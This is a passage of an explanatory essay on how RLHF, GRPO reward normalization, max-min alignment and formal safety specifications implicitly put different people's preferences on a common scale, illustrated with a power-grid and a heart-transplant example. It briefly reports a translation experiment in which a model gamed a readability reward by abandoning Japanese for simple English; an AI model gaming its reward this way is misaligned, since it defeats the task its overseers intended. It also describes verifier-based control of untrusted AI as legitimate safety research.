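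The symmetry condition also fails where a common scale matters most, when a small group has much more at stake than everyone else. Preferences are then asymmetric by definition, so the proof does not cover the patients who need ventilators. When 60% prefer y by 2 units and 40% prefer z by 4, z has the higher average utility, but the sign estimator picks y because y gets 54% of the judgments. Standard fitting also picks y, and the two methods always agree when there are only two answers.

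### How much welfare comparisons can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how bad the result can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

They assume that everyone is equally noisy and that each person's utilities lie between 0 and β noise units. If each person judges one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

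(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers, even with an unlimited number of people.

| β, the largest possible utility | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven ceiling for standard fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An example with β = 5 shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20% of users give one special answer a utility of 5 and every other answer 0. The remaining 80% give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.5. When the special answer is compared with any other, the first group almost always chooses it, and the second group chooses it 38% of the time. It wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other answer. Its average utility is 1.0, against 0.4 for the others, but the comparison data don't show this difference.

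Under the formula, a very weak preference adds about 25 votes per 100 people for each unit of strength, while a preference of 5 units adds 9.9 votes per unit. The very weak preference therefore counts 2.53 times as much per unit, which is the figure in the table.

As β gets smaller, the unavoidable loss disappears, because the choices of people who make many mistakes reflect the strength of their preferences almost proportionally. As β grows, choices become more reliable but reveal less about the strength of preferences. Developers usually want careful judges, even though their choices make it harder to find the answer with the highest average utility.

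The ceiling on distortion for standard fitting applies when the language model's behaviour can change without limit. When the model has to stay close to its original behaviour, as it usually does, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose most judgments compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which the model can hardly ever give. The fitted scores then mostly reflect how a and b compare with c, and can rank a and b in the wrong order.

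Gölz and colleagues prove that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest distortion in the table with or without this restriction. It finds a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in a head-to-head vote. It still follows the majority when there are only two answers, so it would also choose y when 54% of people prefer it. The guarantee limits how much utility can be lost through that mistake.

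These guarantees depend on the cap on utilities. Suppose a neighbour has 1 noise unit at stake and a patient has 1,000. Then β must be at least 1,000, and the best possible guarantee is one five-hundredth of the achievable utility. Setting β at 5 would improve the guarantee only by assuming that nobody has as much at stake as the patient.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) reduce the loss by giving different answers to different groups of users. Their method achieves the lowest possible distortion for every group at once, even when groups overlap, and the distortion is close to 1 for a group whose members share a favourite. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.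 Giving each group its own favourite avoids much of the need to weigh one group against another, but the city can't give residents and businesses different rules for the same shortage.

Developers can also collect more information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. The time people take to choose can indicate how strongly they feel. With this information, developers could find that the 40% feel more strongly than the 60%. But as long as they estimate strength from how consistently people choose, they are still measuring it in units of the noise in those choices.

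### Asking how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five people. Giving an amount took each person roughly 6–10% longer per pair than simply choosing an answer. In one high-value case, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just an error message, "#NAME?". In a low-value case, both answers were accurate and one was more informative. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone.

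This separates how strongly people prefer an answer from how consistently they choose it, so correcting medical advice can count for more than correcting a spelling mistake. But Whitfill and Slocum then divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. They justify this by saying that multiplying all of one person's utilities by a constant doesn't change her preferences, and they see their task as serving one developer's preferences rather than combining the preferences of different people.

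When the five people's amounts go into one dataset, however, dividing each person's amounts by a different number changes how much each person counts relative to the others. The division is then a form of variance normalization. If one person judged mostly dangerous medical errors and another mostly questions of style, the division would make their typical amounts equally large.

### Protecting the worst-off group

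Some researchers want to help the worst-off group instead of maximizing average utility. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024 called MaxMin-RLHF. As Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) describe it in *SharedRep-RLHF*, developers first fit a separate reward model to each group's judgments, then train the language model to maximize the average reward of the group with the lowest average, again with a penalty for drifting.

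Finding the group with the lowest well-being requires comparing levels, but pairwise judgments provide only differences. If we add 10 to every score in one group's reward model, the gaps between scores, the predicted choices and the loss all stay the same. In Rawat's DPO example, the recovered rewards have the right gaps within each situation, but their levels are 0.76 too low in one situation and 0.10 too high in another.

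Suppose group 1 prefers y by 2 units and group 2 prefers z by 4. The judgments fit all of these scores equally well:

| Group 1's scores for y, z | Group 2's scores for y, z | Lowest score under y | Lowest score under z | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 0, 4 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 12, 10 | 0, 4 | 0 | 4 | z |
| 2, 0 | 10, 14 | 2 | 0 | y |

Whichever group has the lower zero counts as worst off, and its preferences prevail. The judgments don't determine the zeros. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate rewards as a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a prompt and its answer inside the language model, so an answer for which all those numbers were 0 would have a reward of 0 for every group. This sets the level of each group's rewards, but it doesn't measure how well off anyone is.

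Mukherjee and colleagues also state that the group with the lowest reward has the most varied ideal mix of answers. Adding a constant to a group's rewards can change whether the group is worst off but doesn't change its ideal mix, so the result can hold only for particular choices of zero point. Noisy choices also produce small gaps between rewards and a more varied ideal mix, so under this result a group would tend to count as badly off because its members chose inconsistently.

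SharedRep-RLHF addresses a different weakness of MaxMin-RLHF, which estimates small groups' preferences poorly because it learns each group's preferences only from that group's judgments. SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's judgments to learn the traits that groups have in common, and then learns how much each group values each trait.

In a test on film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were both short and positive. When the minority made up 1% of people, its average score was 0.69 under SharedRep-RLHF and 0.59 under MaxMin-RLHF. On school mathematics problems, SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority made up 10% of people or less, but worse at 15% and 20%.

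In these tests, the researchers defined each group's true score themselves, for example as 70% positivity and 30% brevity, so they also chose the levels. With real people, developers would need a common reference point, such as an outcome that everyone agrees is equally bad for every group.

They could avoid comparing levels by measuring each group's gain over the model's current answers, which can be estimated in noise units from pairwise judgments. The model's current behaviour then becomes the fallback point. If it currently gives z, group 2 would lose four units from a switch to y, so protecting the group that gains least means keeping z. If it currently gives y, group 1 would lose two units from a switch to z, so the same rule means keeping y.

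## Dividing by the standard deviation during reinforcement learning

Developers train the language model with reinforcement learning, using scores from a reward model or an automatic checker to make high-scoring answers more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, rescales the scores again.

For each prompt, the language model writes several answers, often eight or sixteen. GRPO then gives each answer a training signal, called its advantage:

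advantage = (reward − average reward of the answers) / standard deviation of their rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is larger the further the advantage is from zero. Suppose a checker scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and two of eight answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

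The division multiplies every signal for a prompt by the same factor. This changes how much the prompt counts compared with other prompts, but not which answer to it gets the highest signal. All prompts train the same model, so an update that improves the answers to one can worsen the answers to another. When the prompts come from different people, the division therefore gives those people different weights, just as changing the unit of their utilities would.

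Dividing by the standard deviation is variance normalization, but developers didn't adopt it to give everyone an equal say. It also uses an unusual option set, the answers the model has just written.

### Why developers divide

Developers divide by the standard deviation mainly because it makes training faster and more stable. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, explain this as an automatic choice of step size. Each update moves the model a short way in the direction that currently looks best. If that direction changes quickly, a long step can overshoot. With pass-or-fail rewards, the variance of a prompt's rewards limits how quickly the direction can change. Dividing therefore produces longer steps on prompts whose rewards vary less, where long steps are safer.

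Ge and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation gives a better guarantee on training speed if the standard deviation averages less than 0.4 and prompts don't interfere with each other. On mathematics problems, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they found no statistically significant difference for one with 7 billion.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 and a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO both leave out the division. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a task that rewarded a small model for using software tools correctly and for following a required format, the model got the format right 0% of the time, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

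### Who gets the training signal

Suppose an assistant recommends films to three equally large groups of users, and a recommendation passes if it matches the film the user watched next. Its recommendations pass 50% of the time for one group, 10% for a group with unusual tastes and 90% for a group with predictable tastes.

If the pass rate is p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A pass then gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a fail gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Ignoring the signs and weighting each by how often it happens, the average size of the signal is

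p·√((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p)·√(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

Without the division, the average size is 2p(1 − p).

| Pass rate | Signal for a pass | Signal for a fail | Average size | Average size without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | −1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | +3 | −0.33 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

The 10% and 90% groups each get 36% as much signal as the 50% group without the division and 60% as much with it. Each of these two groups' share of the total rises from 21% to 27%, so the division makes the three groups' signals more equal, but not fully equal.

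This explains why two recent papers seem to disagree about whom GRPO favours. Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, 2026) say that GRPO suppresses groups with extreme pass rates, because they compare the groups with each other, and 0.6 is less than 1.0. Bay and Yearick (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026) say that GRPO gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, because they compare training with and without the division, and 60% is more than 36%. Both papers have the numbers right, but Wang, Peters and colleagues blame the normalization for an imbalance that would be larger without it.

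Neither comparison is neutral. Giving every group an equal signal would be one version of equal say. Training without the division aims instead to maximize the average pass rate, so a gain of one percentage point counts the same for every group. Bay and Yearick show that with the division and many answers per prompt, training maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the pass rate. A small improvement in p then has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for the 50% group and 3.3 for the other two.

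The weights can change whose preferences prevail. Suppose an update would raise the 50% group's pass rate by four points and lower the 10% group's by three. Training would favor the update without the division, since the gain is larger. Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the gain count for about 0.08 and the loss for about 0.10, so training pushes against the update. The same would happen if the 90% group lost the three points instead. The division protects the best-served group as much as the worst-served one, so it can't be defended as a way of helping the worst off.

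If GRPO divided by the variance, p(1 − p), instead of the standard deviation, every group would get the same average signal, 2. But a pass in a group with a 1% pass rate would then get a signal of about 100, so a few lucky answers could push training in the wrong direction.

### When every answer passes or every answer fails

The averages in the table assume unlimited answers per prompt. With eight, all the answers to a prompt often get the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so the prompt has no effect on training. This happens to 43% of prompts from the 10% and 90% groups but to fewer than 1% from the 50% group. As a result, dividing by the standard deviation raises the extreme groups' signal from 36% of the 50% group's to only about 45%.

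Bay and Yearick measured the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on 215,608 mathematics problems that a language model had attempted 64 times each. They counted a problem as extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. With unlimited answers per problem, the division would raise the extreme problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated training run with eight answers per problem, it raised their share from 14.3% to 17.0%. By the end of that run, the hardest quarter of the problems had an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it.

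Small samples also weaken the signal from rare successes. If a group's true pass rate is 10%, a pass should get +3. But if any of eight sampled answers passes, the measured pass rate is at least one in eight, so a pass gets at most +2.65. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this error. This error matters most for people whose preferences the model rarely satisfies, since they depend on its rare successes.

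### Apple's Personalized GRPO

Normalizing different people's rewards together can also train a model away from answers that are good for a particular user. Suppose answers written for Ann score 0.8 on average and answers written for Ben score 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. An answer for Ben that scores 0.4 is better than usual, and normalizing it against Ben's own rewards gives +1. If a developer pools the two users' rewards, the average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.27, so the same answer gets −0.56 and training makes it less likely. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) shows that pooling can get both the average and the standard deviation wrong for an individual user.

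Wang and colleagues propose Personalized GRPO, which keeps a running average and standard deviation of all past rewards for each group of users and measures new answers against those. They tested it on the viewing histories of about 6,000 people, whom they sorted into ten groups by age, gender and occupation. An 8-billion-parameter model used each person's profile and recent films to choose the next film from four options. It was right 65.77% of the time when trained with Personalized GRPO and 63.79% with ordinary GRPO.

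In a separate comparison on the same film data, personalized GRPO had an accuracy of 75.66%, compared with 71.90% for standard GRPO. It also slightly reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Another personalization method had almost the same accuracy, 75.31%, but a gap of 23.2 points. Wang and colleagues also trained models to write reviews of songs and books and to describe music. Personalized GRPO improved most measures of how closely the text matched the reference text, though often by very little.

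The results support keeping separate records for groups, since assigning users to groups at random removed the benefit. They don't show that the groups had equal influence. Wang and colleagues say their method ensures equitable contributions whatever a group's pass rate, and illustrate the problem with pass rates of 90%, 10% and 50%. But if a group's pass rate stays at 10%, its past rewards have an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the same values ordinary GRPO would use with plenty of answers per prompt. The average signals for the three groups are therefore still 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0.

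The average size of the signal is a better guide to how strongly each group affects the model than the average *squared* signal. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the average squared signal 1 for every group. For the 10% group, it is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1. However, Bay and Yearick prove that the update from a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, if the contrast between right and wrong answers is held fixed.

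Personalized GRPO helps the extreme groups when there are few answers per prompt. If all eight answers from the 10% group fail, ordinary GRPO gives no signal, but Personalized GRPO compares them with the group's past average and gives each one an advantage of −0.33. This raises the 10% group's signal from about 45% to 60% of the 50% group's. The running averages may also help when pass rates change or vary between prompts.

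In the film test, the model can recommend a different film to each user. The groups therefore compete only for influence over what the model learns, whereas on the grid they compete over a single shared rule.

### Two answers per prompt

Some developers save computing time by sampling only two answers per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then preserves only which answer had the higher reward. The average is halfway between the two rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so the better answer gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large or small the gap is.

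If a patient's two answers have rewards of 1,000 and 0 and a neighbour's have rewards of 1 and 0, both prompts produce the same signals after dividing by the standard deviation. The zero-one rule has the same effect when there are only two options. Even if a developer had somehow measured everyone's stakes on a common scale, the division would discard those measurements and leave something close to a majority vote.

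The division isn't always what makes the majority win, though. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. They wanted its answers to vary as much as people's do. Each answer's reward was twice the share of people who gave it, minus a penalty if the model's other answer matched it.

Suppose 60% of people say yes and 40% say no. If the model's two answers are the same, both get the same reward, so neither gets a signal. If they differ, "yes" gets 1.2 and "no" gets 0.8, so training always favours "yes". The penalty was supposed to keep the answers varied, but it applies to both answers or neither, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average reward.

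After training with two answers per question, the model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time on 97% of the test questions. Its squared error against the real distribution of opinion rose from 0.20 to 0.49 without the division and was 0.51 with it. Here the cause was subtracting the average, which is harmless when each answer's reward depends only on that answer. Giving each answer credit for its effect on the total reward of both answers reduced the error to 0.08.

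### Combining several rewards

Developers often train on several rewards at once, such as one for accuracy and one for readability. They usually add up the rewards for each answer and apply GRPO to the totals. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward that varies most then dominates the training signal. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with that signal are 0.20 and 0.98.

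In one test, they rewarded a model for accurate and readable Japanese translations. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, answering instead in simple English that the readability formula scored at 0.99.

Ichihara and colleagues instead divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them together. Two unrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the combined signal. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the resulting translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for translations from ordinary GRPO.

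Liu and colleagues also divide each reward separately, but for a different reason. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and one answer fails both. Ordinary GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. Dividing each reward separately gives passing both tests twice the advantage of passing one. In their experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming, this usually gave better results than ordinary GRPO.

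When the rewards represent different people's preferences, dividing each reward by its own standard deviation determines how much weight each person's preferences get. Suppose a model proposes rules for the power grid, and its rewards are the residents' and businesses' scores for A, B, C and the hopeless rule D.

| Rules the model proposes | Highest signal if scores are added first | Highest signal if each group's scores are divided first |
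|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | C |
| A, C | C | Tie |
| A, B, C, D | C | A |

The first method still depends on the units in which the groups report. The second doesn't, but its weights depend on which rules the model happens to propose. If the model proposes one terrible rule, it can accidentally change the winner, which previously required an engineer to add D to the list.

A developer can avoid this by fixing the scale before training. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), on training a medical model, calculates each reward's average and standard deviation once, from a reference set, and uses them throughout training. This stops the weights from drifting, but it lets whoever chooses the reference set determine the weights. *ORPG* (2026) calibrates its helpfulness and safety rewards in advance, then subtracts each reward's own average and divides both by the same number, which leaves their relative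 weights unchanged.

Equal influence can also be the wrong aim. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four training runs based on Liu and colleagues' method, all of which failed. Two also had technical problems, but the paper attributes the other two failures to the additional rewards diluting the signal for correct answers. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) replaces fixed weights with weights that shift toward objectives the model hasn't yet satisfied.

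Setting explicit weights may not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems correctly and for keeping its answers short. Halving the weight on shortness barely changed how often the model exceeded the length limit, because keeping answers short was much easier to learn than solving the problems correctly.

Rewarding shortness only when the answer was correct worked better. On one set of competition problems, accuracy with the paper's method rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. This reward puts correctness ahead of shortness, much as residents and businesses could agree to keep every ventilator powered before dividing up the remaining electricity.

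## What happens when the sum becomes a formal safety rule

Training pushes a model towards high scores but doesn't guarantee how it will behave. Some researchers want proof that an AI system will stay within a written rule before anyone relies on it. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out this approach in 2024 and called it guaranteed safe AI.

The approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. For the grid controller, it would cover how demand changes, when lines overload, and which homes and businesses lose power when the controller opens a switch.
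- A safety specification says which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the controller, acting in the world model, meets the specification.

ARIA's *Funded projects* calls these proofs certificates and describes them as "efficiently checkable". A certificate can be very hard to find but easy to check, so people can let a powerful AI system search for one without trusting the system.

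Stakeholders' preferences enter through the specification. Engineers can compare a world model with measurements, and mathematicians can examine a verifier, but neither can work out which outcomes are acceptable without asking what people want. In *Safeguarded AI*, the research plan for a British programme based on this approach, Ammann says that specifications reflect choices about "acceptable risk levels or tradeoffs between competing preferences".

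### ARIA's search for bargaining solutions

The British research agency ARIA is spending £59 million on the programme. In October 2024 the agency published a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), for economists, lawyers and other social scientists. Among other things, it asked for "quantitative bargaining solutions" to "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". It offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months.

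One suggestion in the call was to combine people's reach-avoid specifications, which list the situations a system must reach or avoid. Residents might demand that every home has power by 9 pm and that no home goes without it for more than two hours. Businesses might demand the same for shops. If the controller can meet both groups' demands, the specification can include them all, and nobody needs a common scale. On an evening with too little electricity, no plan meets them all. For such cases, the suggestion was to turn the demands into a score for each possible course of events, so that a system could still rank the plans. If the score adds up how badly each plan fails residents and businesses, someone has to decide how much failing one group counts relative to failing the other.

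ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six teams it funded, including one for a project called "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems". Markus Brill leads the project at the University of Warwick, with Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg, Davide Grossi, Jobst Heitzig and Wes Holliday. They plan to use social choice theory to collect and combine people's views about acceptable risks. The project description gives aims but no results, and it doesn't say how they would put different people's views on one scale.

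ARIA planned for the teams to start in March 2025, so an 18-month project would have ended around September 2026. In May 2026, Ammann still listed bargaining solutions among the programme's open challenges, and raised the further difficulty that designers may have only partial information about people's preferences. Boehmer, Heitzig and Holliday are organizing the next SC4AI workshop, on social choice and AI safety, in Montréal in February 2027.

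The programme around them has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, explained that the agency had stopped funding specialized AI for this work because he expected general-purpose models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking specifications. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and the programme will end in late 2027.

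ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. The agency has cancelled a second round of funding for physical systems, the category that includes power grids, according to its *Safeguarded AI* overview page. This makes the common scale less urgent for ARIA's first demonstrations, because almost everyone who relies on a firewall wants it to keep intruders out. But Ammann still lists balancing energy grids as a possible use, and people's interests do conflict there.

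### One controller, two correct verdicts

Suppose the city limits the combined harm to residents and businesses. It measures residents' harm in hours without evening power per month, and businesses' harm in thousands of euros of lost trade. The design team divides each by the worst month it can conceive of, which is 10 hours for residents and €100,000 for businesses. The rule is

residents' hours / 10 + businesses' losses / 100 ≤ 1

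In the worst month possible under the world model, the controller causes residents to lose 8 hours and businesses to lose €20,000. The total is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so the controller passes.

Suppose someone on the team points out that emergency generators would always start after 8 hours, so residents could never lose power for longer. The team changes the 10 to an 8. The total becomes 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the same controller fails.

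A verifier could prove both verdicts without contradiction because they are theorems about different rules, one containing the number 10 and the other the number 8. Neither proof gives the city a reason to prefer one number to the other.

| Worst conceivable month for residents | Total for this controller | Verdict | Hours residents may lose if businesses lose €20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.2 | Fails | 6.4 |
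| 10 hours | 1.0 | Passes | 8 |
| 20 hours | 0.6 | Passes | 16 |

In the last row, including a 20-hour blackout makes every smaller harm count for less, just as adding rule D to the engineer's list reduced the businesses' weight. The resulting rule lets residents lose power for 16 hours. This could surprise a cautious team that imagined a worse disaster in order to make the rule stricter.

A limit also makes the zero point matter. Adding a constant to one group's scores can change whether the sum meets a fixed limit, even though it leaves the ranking of options by their sums unchanged. One kind of specification that Ammann describes limits the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. The city could measure hours of lost power against the same baseline.

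Suppose another controller makes residents lose 8 hours and businesses lose €25,000. On the original scale its total is 1.05, so it fails. But residents would have lost 4 hours even without a controller, while businesses would have lost nothing. If the city sets the residents' zero at 4 hours, their harm is (8 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.67. The total is then 0.92, and the controller passes. The outcome without a controller now plays the same role as the fallback point in bargaining.

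The city could avoid adding up harms by giving each group its own limit, such as 8 hours for residents and €20,000 for businesses. A verifier can check both limits without converting hours into euros. This works as long as some controller can meet both. If none can in a bad winter, the city has to relax at least one limit. It then has to decide how many extra hours residents should lose to save businesses €1,000, which means choosing an exchange rate between hours and euros.

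### A proof about governing a society

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, apply formal guarantees to a hypothetical AI agent that makes decisions for a whole society, such as setting tax rates. People report a utility for each possible state of society, and a formula combines the reports into one number, for example by averaging them. They call the agent aligned if it always takes the actions that maximize the expected total of this number over time, with later periods counting for less.

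Getting close to that maximum requires a very accurate world model, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer also define a weaker standard. An action is safe if, with high probability, some policy could still achieve at least a chosen level of welfare, ω, afterward. They prove that a filter can enforce this standard on any AI system, however opaque, by blocking every action it can't show to be safe.

The formal safety rule assumes that everyone's utilities lie between the same minimum and maximum. The agent can't ask the whole population about every possible future, so it asks a sample. The bounds limit how far the people it didn't ask can move the true average from the sample's.

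Berdoz and Wattenhofer correctly say that the bounds don't imply that people's utilities are comparable. But averaging utilities does require comparable units, as they note in their appendix, citing Arrow's result. They treat what can be compared as a philosophical question that affects every system built on human feedback, and leave it outside the scope of their paper.

The zero-one rule requires each person's scores to span the whole scale, so shared bounds alone don't satisfy it. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person might use the whole range while another gives every state a score between 4 and 6. If the instructions tell everyone to score their worst state 0 and their best 10, the average gives the same ranking as relative utilitarianism. If the instructions leave this open, people who avoid extreme scores have less influence.

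Suppose each year counts 90% as much as the year before. An action leaves only one possible future, in which residents score 2 and businesses score 9 every year. If the two groups are equally large, the average is 5.5. Adding up the years multiplies this by 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10, which gives 55. If ω is 50, the action is safe. Now suppose businesses halve all their scores. Their preferences are the same, and their scores are still within the bounds, but the average falls to 3.25 and the total to 32.5, so the action is no longer safe.

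The filter includes a margin for error, which grows if the world model is less accurate, if the agent asks fewer people, or if it simulates fewer possible futures. The margin doesn't account for putting people's preferences on the wrong scale, and nobody could calculate an allowance for that without first saying what the right scale is.

### Averaging people's priorities for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) combined real people's preferences about what the American system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. They showed each of 26 people recruited from academic communities pairs of outcomes for the whole system. One outcome might add more years of life per heart, for example, while the other gave more transplants to disadvantaged patients.

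Zilberstein and colleagues scaled each outcome's six measures from 0 to 1. Their algorithm used about 40 comparisons per person to estimate how much weight each participant gave each measure. A participant's utility for an outcome is the weighted sum of its six measures. On ten further comparisons per person, the estimated weights predicted 76% of the answers.

A person's choices don't determine the unit of her weights, so Zilberstein and colleagues use two normalizations, which they call equivalent. One makes her weights add up to 1, and the other makes their squares add up to 1. The normalizations are equivalent for one person because both preserve the ratios between her weights.

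The normalizations stop being equivalent when someone adds up the weights of different people. Suppose Ann cares only about years of life, while Ben cares equally about years of life and access for disadvantaged patients. One policy would raise the years-of-life score by 0.10, and another would raise the access score by 0.27. Ann prefers the first policy and Ben prefers the second, whichever normalization we use.

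| Normalization | Ann's weights (life, access) | Ben's weights (life, access) | Total for the life policy | Total for the access policy | Who gets their way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.135 | Ann |
| Squares add up to 1 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.171 | 0.191 | Ben |

Ben's weights are 41% larger in the second row, and Ann's are the same. Someone who cared equally about all six measures would gain even more from the switch, with weights about 2.4 times as large.

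These two normalizations are versions of the main competing rules from moral philosophy and welfare economics. If every combination of scores between 0 and 1 is conceivable, a person's utility ranges from 0, when every measure is at its worst, to the sum of her weights, when every measure is at its best. Making her weights add up to 1 is therefore the zero-one rule. If the measures vary independently and by the same amount, the variance of her utility is proportional to the sum of her squared weights, so making those squares add up to 1 is variance normalization.

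Zilberstein and colleagues do add across people. They averaged the 26 participants' weights, using the version in which each person's weights add up to 1, and looked for the allocation policy that scored best under those averages. Years of life gained had an average weight of 0.37 and survival on the waiting list had 0.28, while none of the other four measures had more than 0.12. They say the mean is only one of many ways to combine the weights.

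Their main finding probably doesn't depend on the scale. In a simulation based on patient records from 2019, their policy achieved 95% of the utility that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for the current American policy. It did better on five of the six measures and worse only on how far hearts travel, which had an average weight of 0.04. Nearly all the participants would presumably prefer the new policy, so giving some participants more weight than others is unlikely to put the current one first.

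The choice of scale could matter more when policies have closer scores. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most years to gain scored 0.430, while the optimized policy scored 0.441. The simple policy gained slightly more years of life per heart (10.21 versus 10.10), but a smaller share of disadvantaged patients received transplants. Participants who care almost only about years of life would prefer the simple policy, so a scale that gave them more weight could rank it first.

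### Whether writing the scale down is enough

Defenders of formal specifications can reply that people can at least inspect a written scale. Anyone can read the 10 and the 100 in the city's specification, whereas training on human feedback sets a scale that no one records.

Ammann argues more generally that as AI systems do more of the work of finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and their assumptions, so people need to audit those most carefully. ARIA is funding tools that would help them do this, for example by exposing hidden assumptions and recording every change. A resident's lawyer could replace the 10 with an 8, rerun the verifier and see the controller fail. Making the equivalent change to a trained model could require retraining it.

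A formal rule can also cover several scales at once. The city could require a proof that the controller passes for every worst case between 8 and 12 hours, which applies Sen's idea of rough comparisons to a safety limit. The rule is then as strict as its strictest scale, so if businesses lose €20,000, residents may lose no more than 6.4 hours. Using a range of worst cases for businesses too would protect both groups, but if the ranges are too wide, no controller will pass. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter has a similar weakness, because it may block every action if its world model is poor. During a power shortage, doing nothing also determines who goes without electricity.

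These are real advantages over training on human feedback, but they help only people who can recognize the scale. Both formal papers state their assumptions openly. A specialist in social choice would notice what follows from calling two normalizations equivalent and then averaging across people, but a patient waiting for a heart transplant probably wouldn't.

The scale may not be written in the specification. Suppose the city's rule defines the worst case for residents as the longest monthly loss of power possible in the world model. An engineer then corrects an error in the model of a substation and finds that residents could lose power for up to 12.5 hours a month. The controller's 8 hours now count as 0.64 instead of 0.8, and if businesses lose €20,000, the rule lets residents lose power for 10 hours instead of 8. Nobody has edited the specification, and the only recorded change is the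 correction to the substation model.

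## Stating the choice so that non-specialists can dispute it

Anyone in the city could read the entry about the substation and still not know that the correction had allowed longer power cuts. Publishing a scale helps people only if they can use what they read to object. A useful disclosure should pass four tests:

- Readers can tell who gains from the scale.
- They can name another scale that the city could have used.
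- They can see what the other scale would change.
- They can take an objection to someone who has to answer it.

If the city publishes only the formula for the zero-one scale, an economist could work out the rest. Most residents couldn't, because the formula treats everyone identically and doesn't mention residents, businesses or any other formula. It also stays the same when an engineer adds the hopeless rule D, even though the winner changes from C to A.

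Halpern and colleagues make a similar case for openness about training on human feedback, arguing that social choice theory makes the assumptions behind it "more transparent and open to mathematical comparison". This helps people who can make such comparisons, but not necessarily non-specialists.

### Four ways to write the scale down

The city could instead describe the zero-one scale in ordinary language.

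| Form | What the city would publish |
|---|---|
| Principle | "Moving residents from their worst rule to their best counts as much as doing so for businesses." |
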